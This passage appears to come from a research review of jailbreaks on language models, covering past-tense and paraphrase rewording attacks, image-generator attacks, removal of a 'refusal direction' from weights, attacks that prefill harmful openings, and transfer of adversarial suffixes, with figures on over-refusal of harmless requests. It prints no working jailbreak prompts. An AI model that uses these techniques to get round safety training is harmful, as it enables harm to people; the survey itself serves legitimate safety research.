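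A later result fits the second hypothesis somewhat better. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found that three newer models gave safe answers to 57.2% of harmful requests in the future tense, compared with 40.0% in the present. The first hypothesis could explain this only if refusal data contained more future-tense requests than direct ones, which seems unlikely. Another possible explanation is that a question about the future invites speculation, and a speculative answer may contain less that a judge would call harmful.

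### Training the model on past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests put in the past tense. They randomly chose 50 of the 100 requests, paired 394 past-tense rewordings of them with a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations. They held out the other 50 requests for testing. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

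The number of refusals stayed the same in every mix, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed. The approximate numbers below follow from the percentages.

| Share of refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

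The 2% mix removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks and raised over-refusal by three percentage points. The resulting model compares well with Llama 3 8B, which had a similar attack success rate of 27% but refused 19% of the harmless requests. The 5% mix removed the remaining successful attacks, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Larger shares of refusals only increased over-refusal further. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

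Which mix is better depends on how many requests come from attackers and how much harm those requests could do. Suppose a service receives 1,000 borderline but harmless requests for every 10 from determined attackers who use the past tense. Going from the 2% mix to the 5% mix would stop two or three more attackers and wrongly refuse 160 more harmless requests. That tradeoff may be acceptable for requests about weapons capable of mass killing but not for requests about minor fraud.

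The new refusals carried over to harmful requests outside the extra training data, so the model did more than memorise 394 sentences. But one model wrote both the training and test rewordings, following the same instructions and using the same tense. A model that had learned to refuse direct instructions and past-tense questions about dangerous subjects would pass this test, even if it still answered harmful requests phrased in some third way. In that case, the training would have taught the model to refuse more forms of request, but not to judge requests by their harm. The test also used only 50 requests, so it could have missed some remaining failures.

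Two further tests would help decide between these readings. Researchers could train a model on past-tense requests and test it on other rewordings, including the future tense. They could also ask it harmless questions about history, which it would wrongly refuse if it had learned to treat the past tense itself as a warning sign. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report neither test for the retrained models. The over-refusal results of Xue and colleagues suggest that harmless past-tense questions would be useful in training too.

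Some evidence suggests that better training on direct requests can, by itself, make a model more resistant to past-tense attacks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained a small reasoning model to reason about safety, using plainly worded harmful requests. Past-tense attacks succeeded substantially less often afterwards, but still often enough that the model wasn't safe.

### Ordinary rewordings

Putting a request in the past tense is a single, deliberately chosen change. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues examined more ordinary variation in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024). They had language models write about 1,000 new questions for each JailbreakBench request, without telling the models to get around any defence. One set paraphrased the requests. For the other, a model wrote questions to fit possible harmful answers, so the questions were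 more varied and included details from those answers.

GPT-4o refused every original request when asked once, and gave a harmful answer to only 3% of them when asked each one 100 times with more randomness. On average, 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases of a request got a harmful answer, and at least one paraphrase worked for 67% of the requests. The questions based on answers got harmful answers more often, with an average of 36 per 1,000 and at least one success for 89% of the requests.

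How serious these results look depends on whether one counts requests or questions. An attacker who can try 1,000 questions will usually find one that works, but a single paraphrase will get a refusal or a harmless answer about 98% of the time. The successes were also unevenly spread, and only 6% of requests had 100 or more successful paraphrases.

GPT-4o therefore still refused most paraphrased requests, but the past tense was unusually effective at getting around its refusals. If paraphrases succeed 2.2% of the time on average, 20 of them should work for at most 37% of requests. Twenty past-tense rewordings worked for 65% of requests, as scored by the Llama 3 judge. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models as judges, though both used JailbreakBench's judging instructions.

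The study also found that GPT-4o readily wrote the harmful questions when given the answers, although it would refuse most of those questions if a user asked them. Training a model to refuse harmful questions evidently doesn't necessarily stop it from writing them.

Natural questions are also harder to filter. Three defences, which remove odd words or test whether an attack still works after small edits, reduced the success rate of earlier attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 0% and 21%. The questions based on answers still succeeded for 82% to 88% of requests, because they read naturally and kept working after small edits.

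GPT-3.5 Turbo was less robust even to the original requests, answering 29% of them, and an average of 264 out of 1,000 paraphrases worked. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers of newer models had included the JailbreakBench requests in their training. If so, low failure rates on the original wording are poor evidence of generalization, because the models had already seen those prompts.

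### Image generators

Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, applied the idea to image generators. The method, PAST2HARM, starts with a past-tense rewording and revises it after each refusal. Mukhopadhyay tested it with 100 harmful requests on Google's Gemini Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the open model Stable Diffusion XL.

The published success rates conflict, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The abstract gives 83% for the Google system, 67% for GPT-Image-2 and 100% for Stable Diffusion XL, while the full results give 69%, 56% and 88% with up to eight attempts. The full results also cover simpler versions of the attack, in which the past tense without adaptive revision succeeded on 57%, 41% and 71% of requests, and the future tense on 30%, 20% and 40%. The three systems rank in the same order in the abstract and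 the full results, and the past tense again does better than the future tense.

These rates are for whole systems, including filters that check the request, the image or both, so they don't show how well refusal training works on its own. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, relies mainly on a filter that checks the finished image. Mukhopadhyay attributes the weakness to safety data that is mostly present-tense instructions, but did not examine the commercial systems' data.

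On Stable Diffusion XL, the adaptive attack succeeded on 31% of requests with no initial rewording, 62% when a simple program changed only the verbs, and 88% when a language model rewrote the whole request. Changing the verb tense thus accounted for about half of the increase, and rewriting the request as a more natural historical question accounted for the rest.

### How newer models do

Old success rates can be too high or too low for newer models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that the models in the original attack studies may have been more susceptible than newer ones. But the 2024 result has held up well. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers and any available code. The rebuilt past-tense attack succeeded on 83.9% of requests to GPT-4o, close to the original 88%. Still, across ten models,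 including GPT-5.1, attacks that only reword the request were the least effective class, with an average success rate of 39.3%, compared with 66.0% for attacks that put the request into code or another formal structure.

Said and Sani tested past-tense requests on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models in late 2025. They wrote 60 harmful requests about topics such as local fraud, exam cheating and homemade firearms, and put each into English and Hausa, a major West African language. The models gave safe answers to 40.0% of the present-tense requests and only 15.6% of the past-tense ones. In English, the rate of safe answers fell from 61.7% to 16.7% for GPT-5.1, from 40.0% to 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 26.7% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

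The weakness clearly persisted after the models of 2024. However, the newer models had already given unsafe answers to 60% of the present-tense requests, so the starting point was very different. Developers may have trained them less thoroughly on exam cheating than on the harms in JailbreakBench, or may not want them to refuse every question about it. The results are therefore better evidence that tense still affects the answers than that it defeats otherwise reliable refusals.

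Other kinds of rewording have become much less effective against some models. Luo and Han reworded requests to be persuasive and allowed up to 80 attempts, which worked for 41% of requests to GPT-4o but only 3% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), single persuasive attempts succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5. The rate rose to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, so a newer version is not always more robust. A model that resists persuasion may still be sensitive to tense.

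### What refusal training does carry over

Developers cannot include every harmful request in training, so refusal training would be nearly useless if it never generalized. It clearly did generalize in the repair experiment, where refusals for 50 requests carried over to 50 others, and in GPT-4o, which refused most paraphrases.

More surprisingly, training in English can carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite Dang and colleagues, who found this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Li and colleagues, who found it for training against toxic output. This may be because models pretrained mainly on English convert other languages into similar internal representations, so training in English affects them all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past and present tenses need distinct representations because the difference between them carries meaning,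 but they did not test this.

The carry-over between languages has limits. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark covering Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, warns that a model with a 90% safety rate in English may comply with 45% to 65% of harmful requests in West African languages. The differences between these languages are consistent with how much text models have seen in each. Said and Sani found a less uniform pattern. GPT-5.1 was safer in English than in Hausa (45.4% vs. 30.8%), but Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa than in English (44.6% vs. 37.1%). They suggest that uncertainty about the language made Claude more cautious. Robustness to translation may depend on how well a model knows the language and on what it does when it is unsure.

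The amount of text a rewording changes is evidently a poor predictor of how many refusals it will defeat. Putting requests in the past tense changes only a few words but defeats many refusals, whereas translation can replace every word and leave refusals largely intact. The effect depends on whether the rewording changes the features that the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

Tense is somewhat useful for deciding whether to refuse a request. Most people who ask how a weapon was made in an earlier period are probably interested in history, and refusing them all would make a model worse at teaching it. But past-tense questions can also elicit instructions that still work. A model that judged requests by what its answer would enable people to do could explain the history and withhold the instructions.

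Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point to defences that check the model's output. A working set of instructions is much the same whatever the tense of the question, so an output detector should face a smaller distribution shift than a refusal rule that depends on how the question is phrased.

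## What refusal training changes inside a model

If a model refuses a direct request but answers the same request rephrased in the past tense, it must still have had the information when it refused. In that case, at least, refusal training changed when the model declines without removing the information. To find out how, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

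### Activations and directions

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to its numbers, and the final list determines the probabilities of the next token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

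To find a direction for harmful requests, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts and subtract the averages:

d = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

Scaling d to length 1 gives a direction r. The reading of an activation x along r is x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + …, with one term for each number in x. For example, if x = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 7. Researchers can raise the reading by adding a positive multiple of r to x, which they call steering. They can also set it to zero, in this example by subtracting 7r, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). If either change alters the model's behaviour, the direction influences that behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

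### One direction that controls refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing the direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Removing it had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) measured drops of 3 to 8 percentage points on TruthfulQA in seven models.

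Some people have made the removal permanent by editing the weights of open models, and have published the results. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gave 20 harmful requests to two of these edited models. Gemma 2 9B complied with 5% before the edit and 100% after it. Llama 3.1 8B went from 57% to 93%. Messenger identified refusals by looking for typical phrases near the start of a reply, so the rates measure whether the models refused, not the quality of their answers. Removing a direction can't teach a model chemistry or programming, so the original models already contained whatever knowledge the edited ones could explain. This makes the refusal training a clear case of surface suppression.

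Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search for such directions, and found regions, spanned by up to five perpendicular directions, in which every direction controlled refusal. Perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms, because removing one can weaken another in later layers. They therefore also looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the model's activations along the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together prevented more refusals than removing the original single direction did.

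*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Some produced moral judgments, and others produced confusion or a reminder that the model isn't human.

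Removing directions gave less uniform results. Depending on the model and the category, removing one category's direction undid 0% to 73.5% of refusals in a mixed test, while removing a direction built from all 11 categories undid 69.5% to 87.1%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found that separate directions for lack of knowledge and for safety affect the reason a model gives for refusing. The original direction seems to be a control that many kinds of refusal share, but only part of the mechanism.

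### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training has its effect. Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a harmful answer is

(probability of starting it) × (probability of continuing it once started).

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.9. It gives harmful answers 0.09% of the time and looks very safe. If a change to the prompt raises the first probability to 0.5, the rate becomes 45%. A model that continued with probability 0.05 would look just as safe in the ordinary test, but the same change would raise its rate only to 2.5%. Ordinary training data hardly distinguishes between these two models. People rarely write examples in which an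 answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and in reinforcement learning a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

To see which kind of model developers were getting, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each token of an answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of the pretrained model it came from. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

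D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model give to token t. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Some of that decline may occur because any text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so the measurement alone doesn't prove that the safety training was shallow.

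When the researchers made the pretrained Llama 2 model begin its replies with a few words of refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to teach it to start one. When the researchers instead began the chat model's reply with the start of a harmful answer, the model continued that answer in about half of the cases.

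The researchers next trained the chat model to recover after starting a harmful answer. The training data included 256 harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals. Half the time the model had to refuse immediately, and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The data also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, which helped preserve its usefulness. The table shows the attack success rates before and after this training.

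| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

A judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down only slightly from 51.8%. Attack success rates fell by the smallest proportion for adversarial suffixes, which still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

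Safety training may affect more of the answer even without examples of recovery. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with a standard method in three models. The staged schedule raised average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the answer's opening words. Shallowness therefore results partly from how developers train models, and they can reduce it.

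### Representing a request as harmful and answering it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found may therefore not represent harm, even though it separates harmful from harmless requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the earlier position, harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the later position, they resembled harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the earlier position seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and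 those at the later position whether the model was about to refuse.

Steering a model along either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse. To distinguish the two, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is the stronger evidence, because a push towards refusal would make the model less likely to say "Certainly". The second is weaker because a model steered towards refusal might say "No" whatever it represented about harm.

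These results suggest that some models have the information needed to refuse a harmful request but do not use it. A developer would need to strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing in these models, whereas a model that failed to recognise harm would need a better representation of it. Neither case requires the model to have a conscious belief or to choose harm knowingly. A representation here is a pattern inside the model that researchers can use to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If steering works, the pattern also affects the output. Because researchers derive it from a particular set of examples, it may also track something that usually accompanies harm, such as a dangerous subject.

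Fine-tuning can break the connection between a model's representation of harm and its refusals while leaving the representation largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal readings of harm. Messenger found a similar case in DarkIdol, a published version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to be uncensored, which complied with 97% of harmful requests. The average readings for harmful and harmless requests were 5.67 standard deviations apart in the original model and 5.45 apart in DarkIdol, and the direction separating them had hardly changed. Intact internal signs of safety training are therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Across 14 models, this separation and compliance had a correlation of only −0.55, and the estimates were imprecise because each used 16 pairs of prompts.

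It is less clear how much of the representation comes from safety training. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction already present in pretrained models, which suggests that training connects an existing distinction to a new response. But Messenger measured separations of only 0.69 and 0.48 in two pretrained Llama models, compared with 5.67 and 8.37 in the chat versions. The two studies may not conflict, because Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat model's direction in the pretrained model, whereas Messenger derived a new direction for each model from a few prompts. Chat training also covers much more than refusals, so even a real difference between the versions may not come from refusal training.

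### Easily switched off does not mean superficial

Removing one direction can disable refusal, and Qi and colleagues needed only six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples to raise Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Because both interventions change the model itself, they don't show that its original refusals were superficial or would have failed on unfamiliar prompts.

One model might refuse a request because it is harmful (Rule A) and another because it is a direct instruction (Rule B), but both could pass their decision through the same direction. Removing that direction would make both models answer everything, although only the second would have failed when someone reworded a request. The experiment therefore can't show which rule a model follows.

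A small internal change can reliably control a model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Removing one direction from the model's activations can defeat refusals on many subjects at once. This shared control is some evidence that the model did not simply memorise a separate reaction to each kind of request during refusal training. We don't yet know which features of a request activate the control, and those features determine whether refusals survive rewording.

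Experiments that edit a model's weights or fine-tune it provide an important measure of how well its refusals survive such changes, but a user who rewords a request does not change the weights. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested this durability by fine-tuning models on school mathematics. The attack success rate nearly quadrupled in models that had learned safety only after pretraining, but barely rose in models whose pretraining had included it. The paper concludes that the first group's alignment was largely superficial. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that safety learned during pretraining better withstands this kind of further training.

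The opening-words experiments leave the model's weights unchanged but start its answer for it, using words that an ordinary user's prompt might never have led it to produce. They show what happens once the model has failed to begin with a refusal, but not whether putting a request in the past tense causes that failure.

### What happens inside when the wording changes

To study the effects of rewording, researchers need to change the prompt and measure the same model's activations. Arditi and colleagues did this for one optimised suffix in one model and found that it suppressed the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues designed suffixes to reduce activation along one of their independent directions, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. So a prompt can have some of the same internal effects as an edit to the weights. The suppression may be incomplete, however, since *Tracing the Dynamics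 of Refusal* found that an earlier pattern associated with refusal often persisted when suffixes suppressed the final signal. Optimised suffixes are also very different from the sentences people normally write.

Zhao and colleagues found that under some jailbreaks, a model's internal readings of harm stayed high while its refusal signal fell. They built a detector from those readings. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the detector was right 75% of the time on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests to a Qwen 2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests. For these prompts, the model's representation of harm was evidently more stable than its decision to refuse.

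That stability doesn't hold for every rewording. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Asking the model to play a character left the harm reading high but lowered the refusal reading. Putting the request into code lowered both. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request in natural language lowered the harm reading but left the refusal reading high, and the model still answered. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction determines whether a model refuses. It also means a detector based on harm readings from the prompt could miss some reworded requests.

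In all three cases, signs of harm appeared or grew stronger once the model was writing its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar by inserting the token that normally marks the start of the model's turn partway through an answer. The later this token came in a harmful answer, the more clearly the activations there distinguished the answer from a harmless one. This may be partly because the harmful text is by then part of the input. But the model has this information before it finishes the answer and could use it to stop.

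*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) makes the closest comparison of wordings. Its model sometimes refused a claim put as a statement but not the same claim put as a question and then affirmed. The activations for the two versions remained different even though the model was now endorsing the same claim. In 12 of 13 such cases, restoring the difference restored the refusal. The researchers selected cases that showed the mismatch, so the result doesn't show how common it is. It does show that the form of a request can leave a difference in the activations that affects refusal even after the meaning is the same again.

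Surface cues also affect refusals of harmless requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) used a refusal direction to find an influential word in each harmless prompt that models had refused. Replacing that word with an innocuous synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points in eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. *EmoRSS* (2026) found that emotional wording shifted both activations and replies towards refusal on harmless requests, but had no consistent effect on harmful ones. A cue can therefore cause over-refusal without helping to bypass refusals of harmful requests.

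Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues analysed attacks that simply change a request's tense. Applying their measurements to past-tense requests would show whether the model stops representing the request as harmful, or still does but fails to refuse. The first result would support training on more varied wordings, and the second would support training the model to refuse when it recognises harm.

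Chua and colleagues tried the second kind of training, fine-tuning models so that harmful requests would activate both the harm and refusal directions at the end of the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. The average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, without an increase in over-refusal. The training also included ordinary refusals, so the link between the two directions may not account for all of the improvement. Unlike the weight-edit experiments, this one tested the changed models on disguised requests, and the models refused many of them.

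## Jailbreaks that transfer between models, and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a new defence on published jailbreaks. The results predict how well the defence will work in future only if later attacks resemble the published ones. Developers have some reason to expect this, because a jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on models from other companies. But attackers also change their methods once a defence blocks the old ones, and then a good result on published jailbreaks may predict very little.

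### Two explanations of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, propose two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. For example, harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer can leave little room for a refusal. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse, such as a computer encoding of ordinary text.

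The usual training objective shows why more data may not resolve a conflict between aims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximises

(average reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the penalty keeps the model's text close to what it produced before. For a given prompt, the best solution satisfies

odds of refusing = (odds before this training) × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the extra reward for a refusal over a harmful answer. Suppose the factor e^(Δ/β) is 1,000. If the starting model would refuse a plain harmful request with odds of 1 to 10, the trained model refuses with odds of 100 to 1, or 99% of the time. If a prompt's instructions lower the starting odds to 1 to 10,000, the trained model refuses with odds of 1 to 10, or 9% of the time. Extra examples bring the model closer to this solution but don't change it. A developer would have to increase the reward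 for refusing or weaken the penalty, and either could make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues likewise expect that scale will not remove competing objectives, because the cause is probably the objective rather than the data or the size of the model.

Mismatched generalization instead implies that new safety data can close the gaps it covers, but new gaps can open as models grow because larger models understand more forms of request. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of them, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the text. The more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

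Their evidence for competing objectives is fairly direct. They tried 30 methods on 32 requests drawn from the companies' own safety testing. Two kinds of instruction that made refusal awkward succeeded on 22% and 25% of requests to GPT-4, while control versions without that feature succeeded on 6% and 0%. The evidence for mismatched generalization is weaker, because the companies had not published their safety data. That explanation also doesn't identify the gaps in advance. For example, nobody could have used it to predict that the past tense would defeat more refusals than the future tense.

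Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that used role play, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it had apparently learned to treat role play itself as a warning sign. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks still worked.

### How far early jailbreaks transferred

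Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find suffixes that made open models comply with harmful requests. They then added the suffixes to 388 requests and sent them to commercial models whose weights they could not see. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with.

| Model | No suffix | Better of two suffixes developed on Vicuna | At least one of several suffixes |
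|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher final rates for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). Extra attempts and suffixes developed on a wider set of open models also raised the rates in the last column, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt. As the search ran longer, transfer improved at first and then declined, which Zou and colleagues saw as a sign that the suffixes were overfitting to the models used in the search.

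These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 comparison, suffixes developed on Vicuna still worked for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. A developer who tested GPT-4o on those suffixes alone would have missed its weakness to requests reworded in the past tense.

### What makes a jailbreak transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained their model on ChatGPT's answers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the effect of such training by fine-tuning three open "student" models on other "teacher" models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in each student's own refusals to keep it safe. Jailbreaks that worked on the students then transferred better to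 their teachers, although the training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

Imitating a model is quite different from sharing its training data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 small pretrained models, three for each of 25 collections of text. The three differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its data. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples, in a different order for each copy, and recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same text, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different text.

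Sharing a collection of text therefore added only 0.03 to the correlation, while sharing a pretraining run added another 0.17. Repeating a run with its original seed didn't restore the agreement, as those models correlated at 0.844. Small differences in how the hardware calculates are thus enough to give a model its own pattern of weaknesses. This may explain why imitation works so well, because a teacher's answers carry information about one trained model that its pretraining data alone cannot supply.

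Even so, the most effective jailbreak prompts transferred well. The top tenth on one model worked 93% as often on a model pretrained separately on the same text. The most successful of 91 attack templates was less consistent, staying the same in only 27% of such pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety examples differed. The models in each comparison shared their safety data, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from that. They also had at most a billion weights, far fewer than commercial models.

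Jailbreaks may also transfer because models have similar internal representations. Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how closely each pair of models matched in which harmless prompts they represented as similar. Transfer was always strong between closely matched pairs, but it was also strong between some pairs that matched less closely. Stronger jailbreaks, which reliably drew detailed harmful answers from the source model, were also more likely to work on other models.

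A jailbreak's strength helps explain why transfer between two models can work better one way than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models. Suffixes developed on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Similarity between the two models can't explain this difference alone, because it is the same both ways. Within each model, a suffix transferred best to other requests when it pushed activations strongly away from the refusal direction and when the request on its own activated that direction only weakly. Similarity of meaning between the requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

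Models may also share weaknesses because their developers use similar safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the nearly equal past-tense rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as a sign that OpenAI had aligned both the same way. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that, among 13 open models, suffixes transferred to many that had learned to refuse from example answers alone, but almost never to those that had also learned from preferences between answers. They failed to transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. The training method may not fully explain this difference, because several of the vulnerable models had also learned by imitating other chat models.

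A model's provider only roughly predicts its weaknesses. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared the answers of 82 models from 24 providers, then chose a defensive prompt for each model by copying one that worked well on another. Copying from the model with the most similar answers worked 4.1% better than copying from a model by the same provider. Answers to harmless questions also helped predict how easily a model could be jailbroken, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on harmless prompts predicts transfer.

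### Image jailbreaks and a limit on transfer

The clearest failures of transfer involve models that accept images as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, developed images that jailbroke whichever models they attacked, even eight at once. But across more than 40 models, the images almost never worked on models they weren't developed to attack. Sharing a language model or image-processing component made no difference. The images transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as versions that started from the same weights and had overlapping training data. In those cases, a judge's harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model.

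Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this with a simple pair of models. Let one model compute

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its list of activations for input x, and w is the set of weights that turns activations into an output. Let the other have rotated activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and correspondingly rotated weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so the two models give the same output for every input, and anything an attacker does to the input has the same effect on both. But if the attacker adds δ directly to the activations, the output of the original model changes by w · δ and that of the rotated model by w · (Qδ). With 4,096 activations and a random rotation, the change that is most damaging to the original typically has about 1% of its effect on the rotated model, and is as likely to help as to harm.

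Gupta and colleagues argue that these models receive text as shared input, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to the activations. Their text suffixes did transfer between such models, though with success rates from 0% to 100%. This is compatible with the results of Angell and colleagues, who measured which prompts a model places close together. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change those distances, so two models can be identical on that measure even if the same change to their activations affects them differently.

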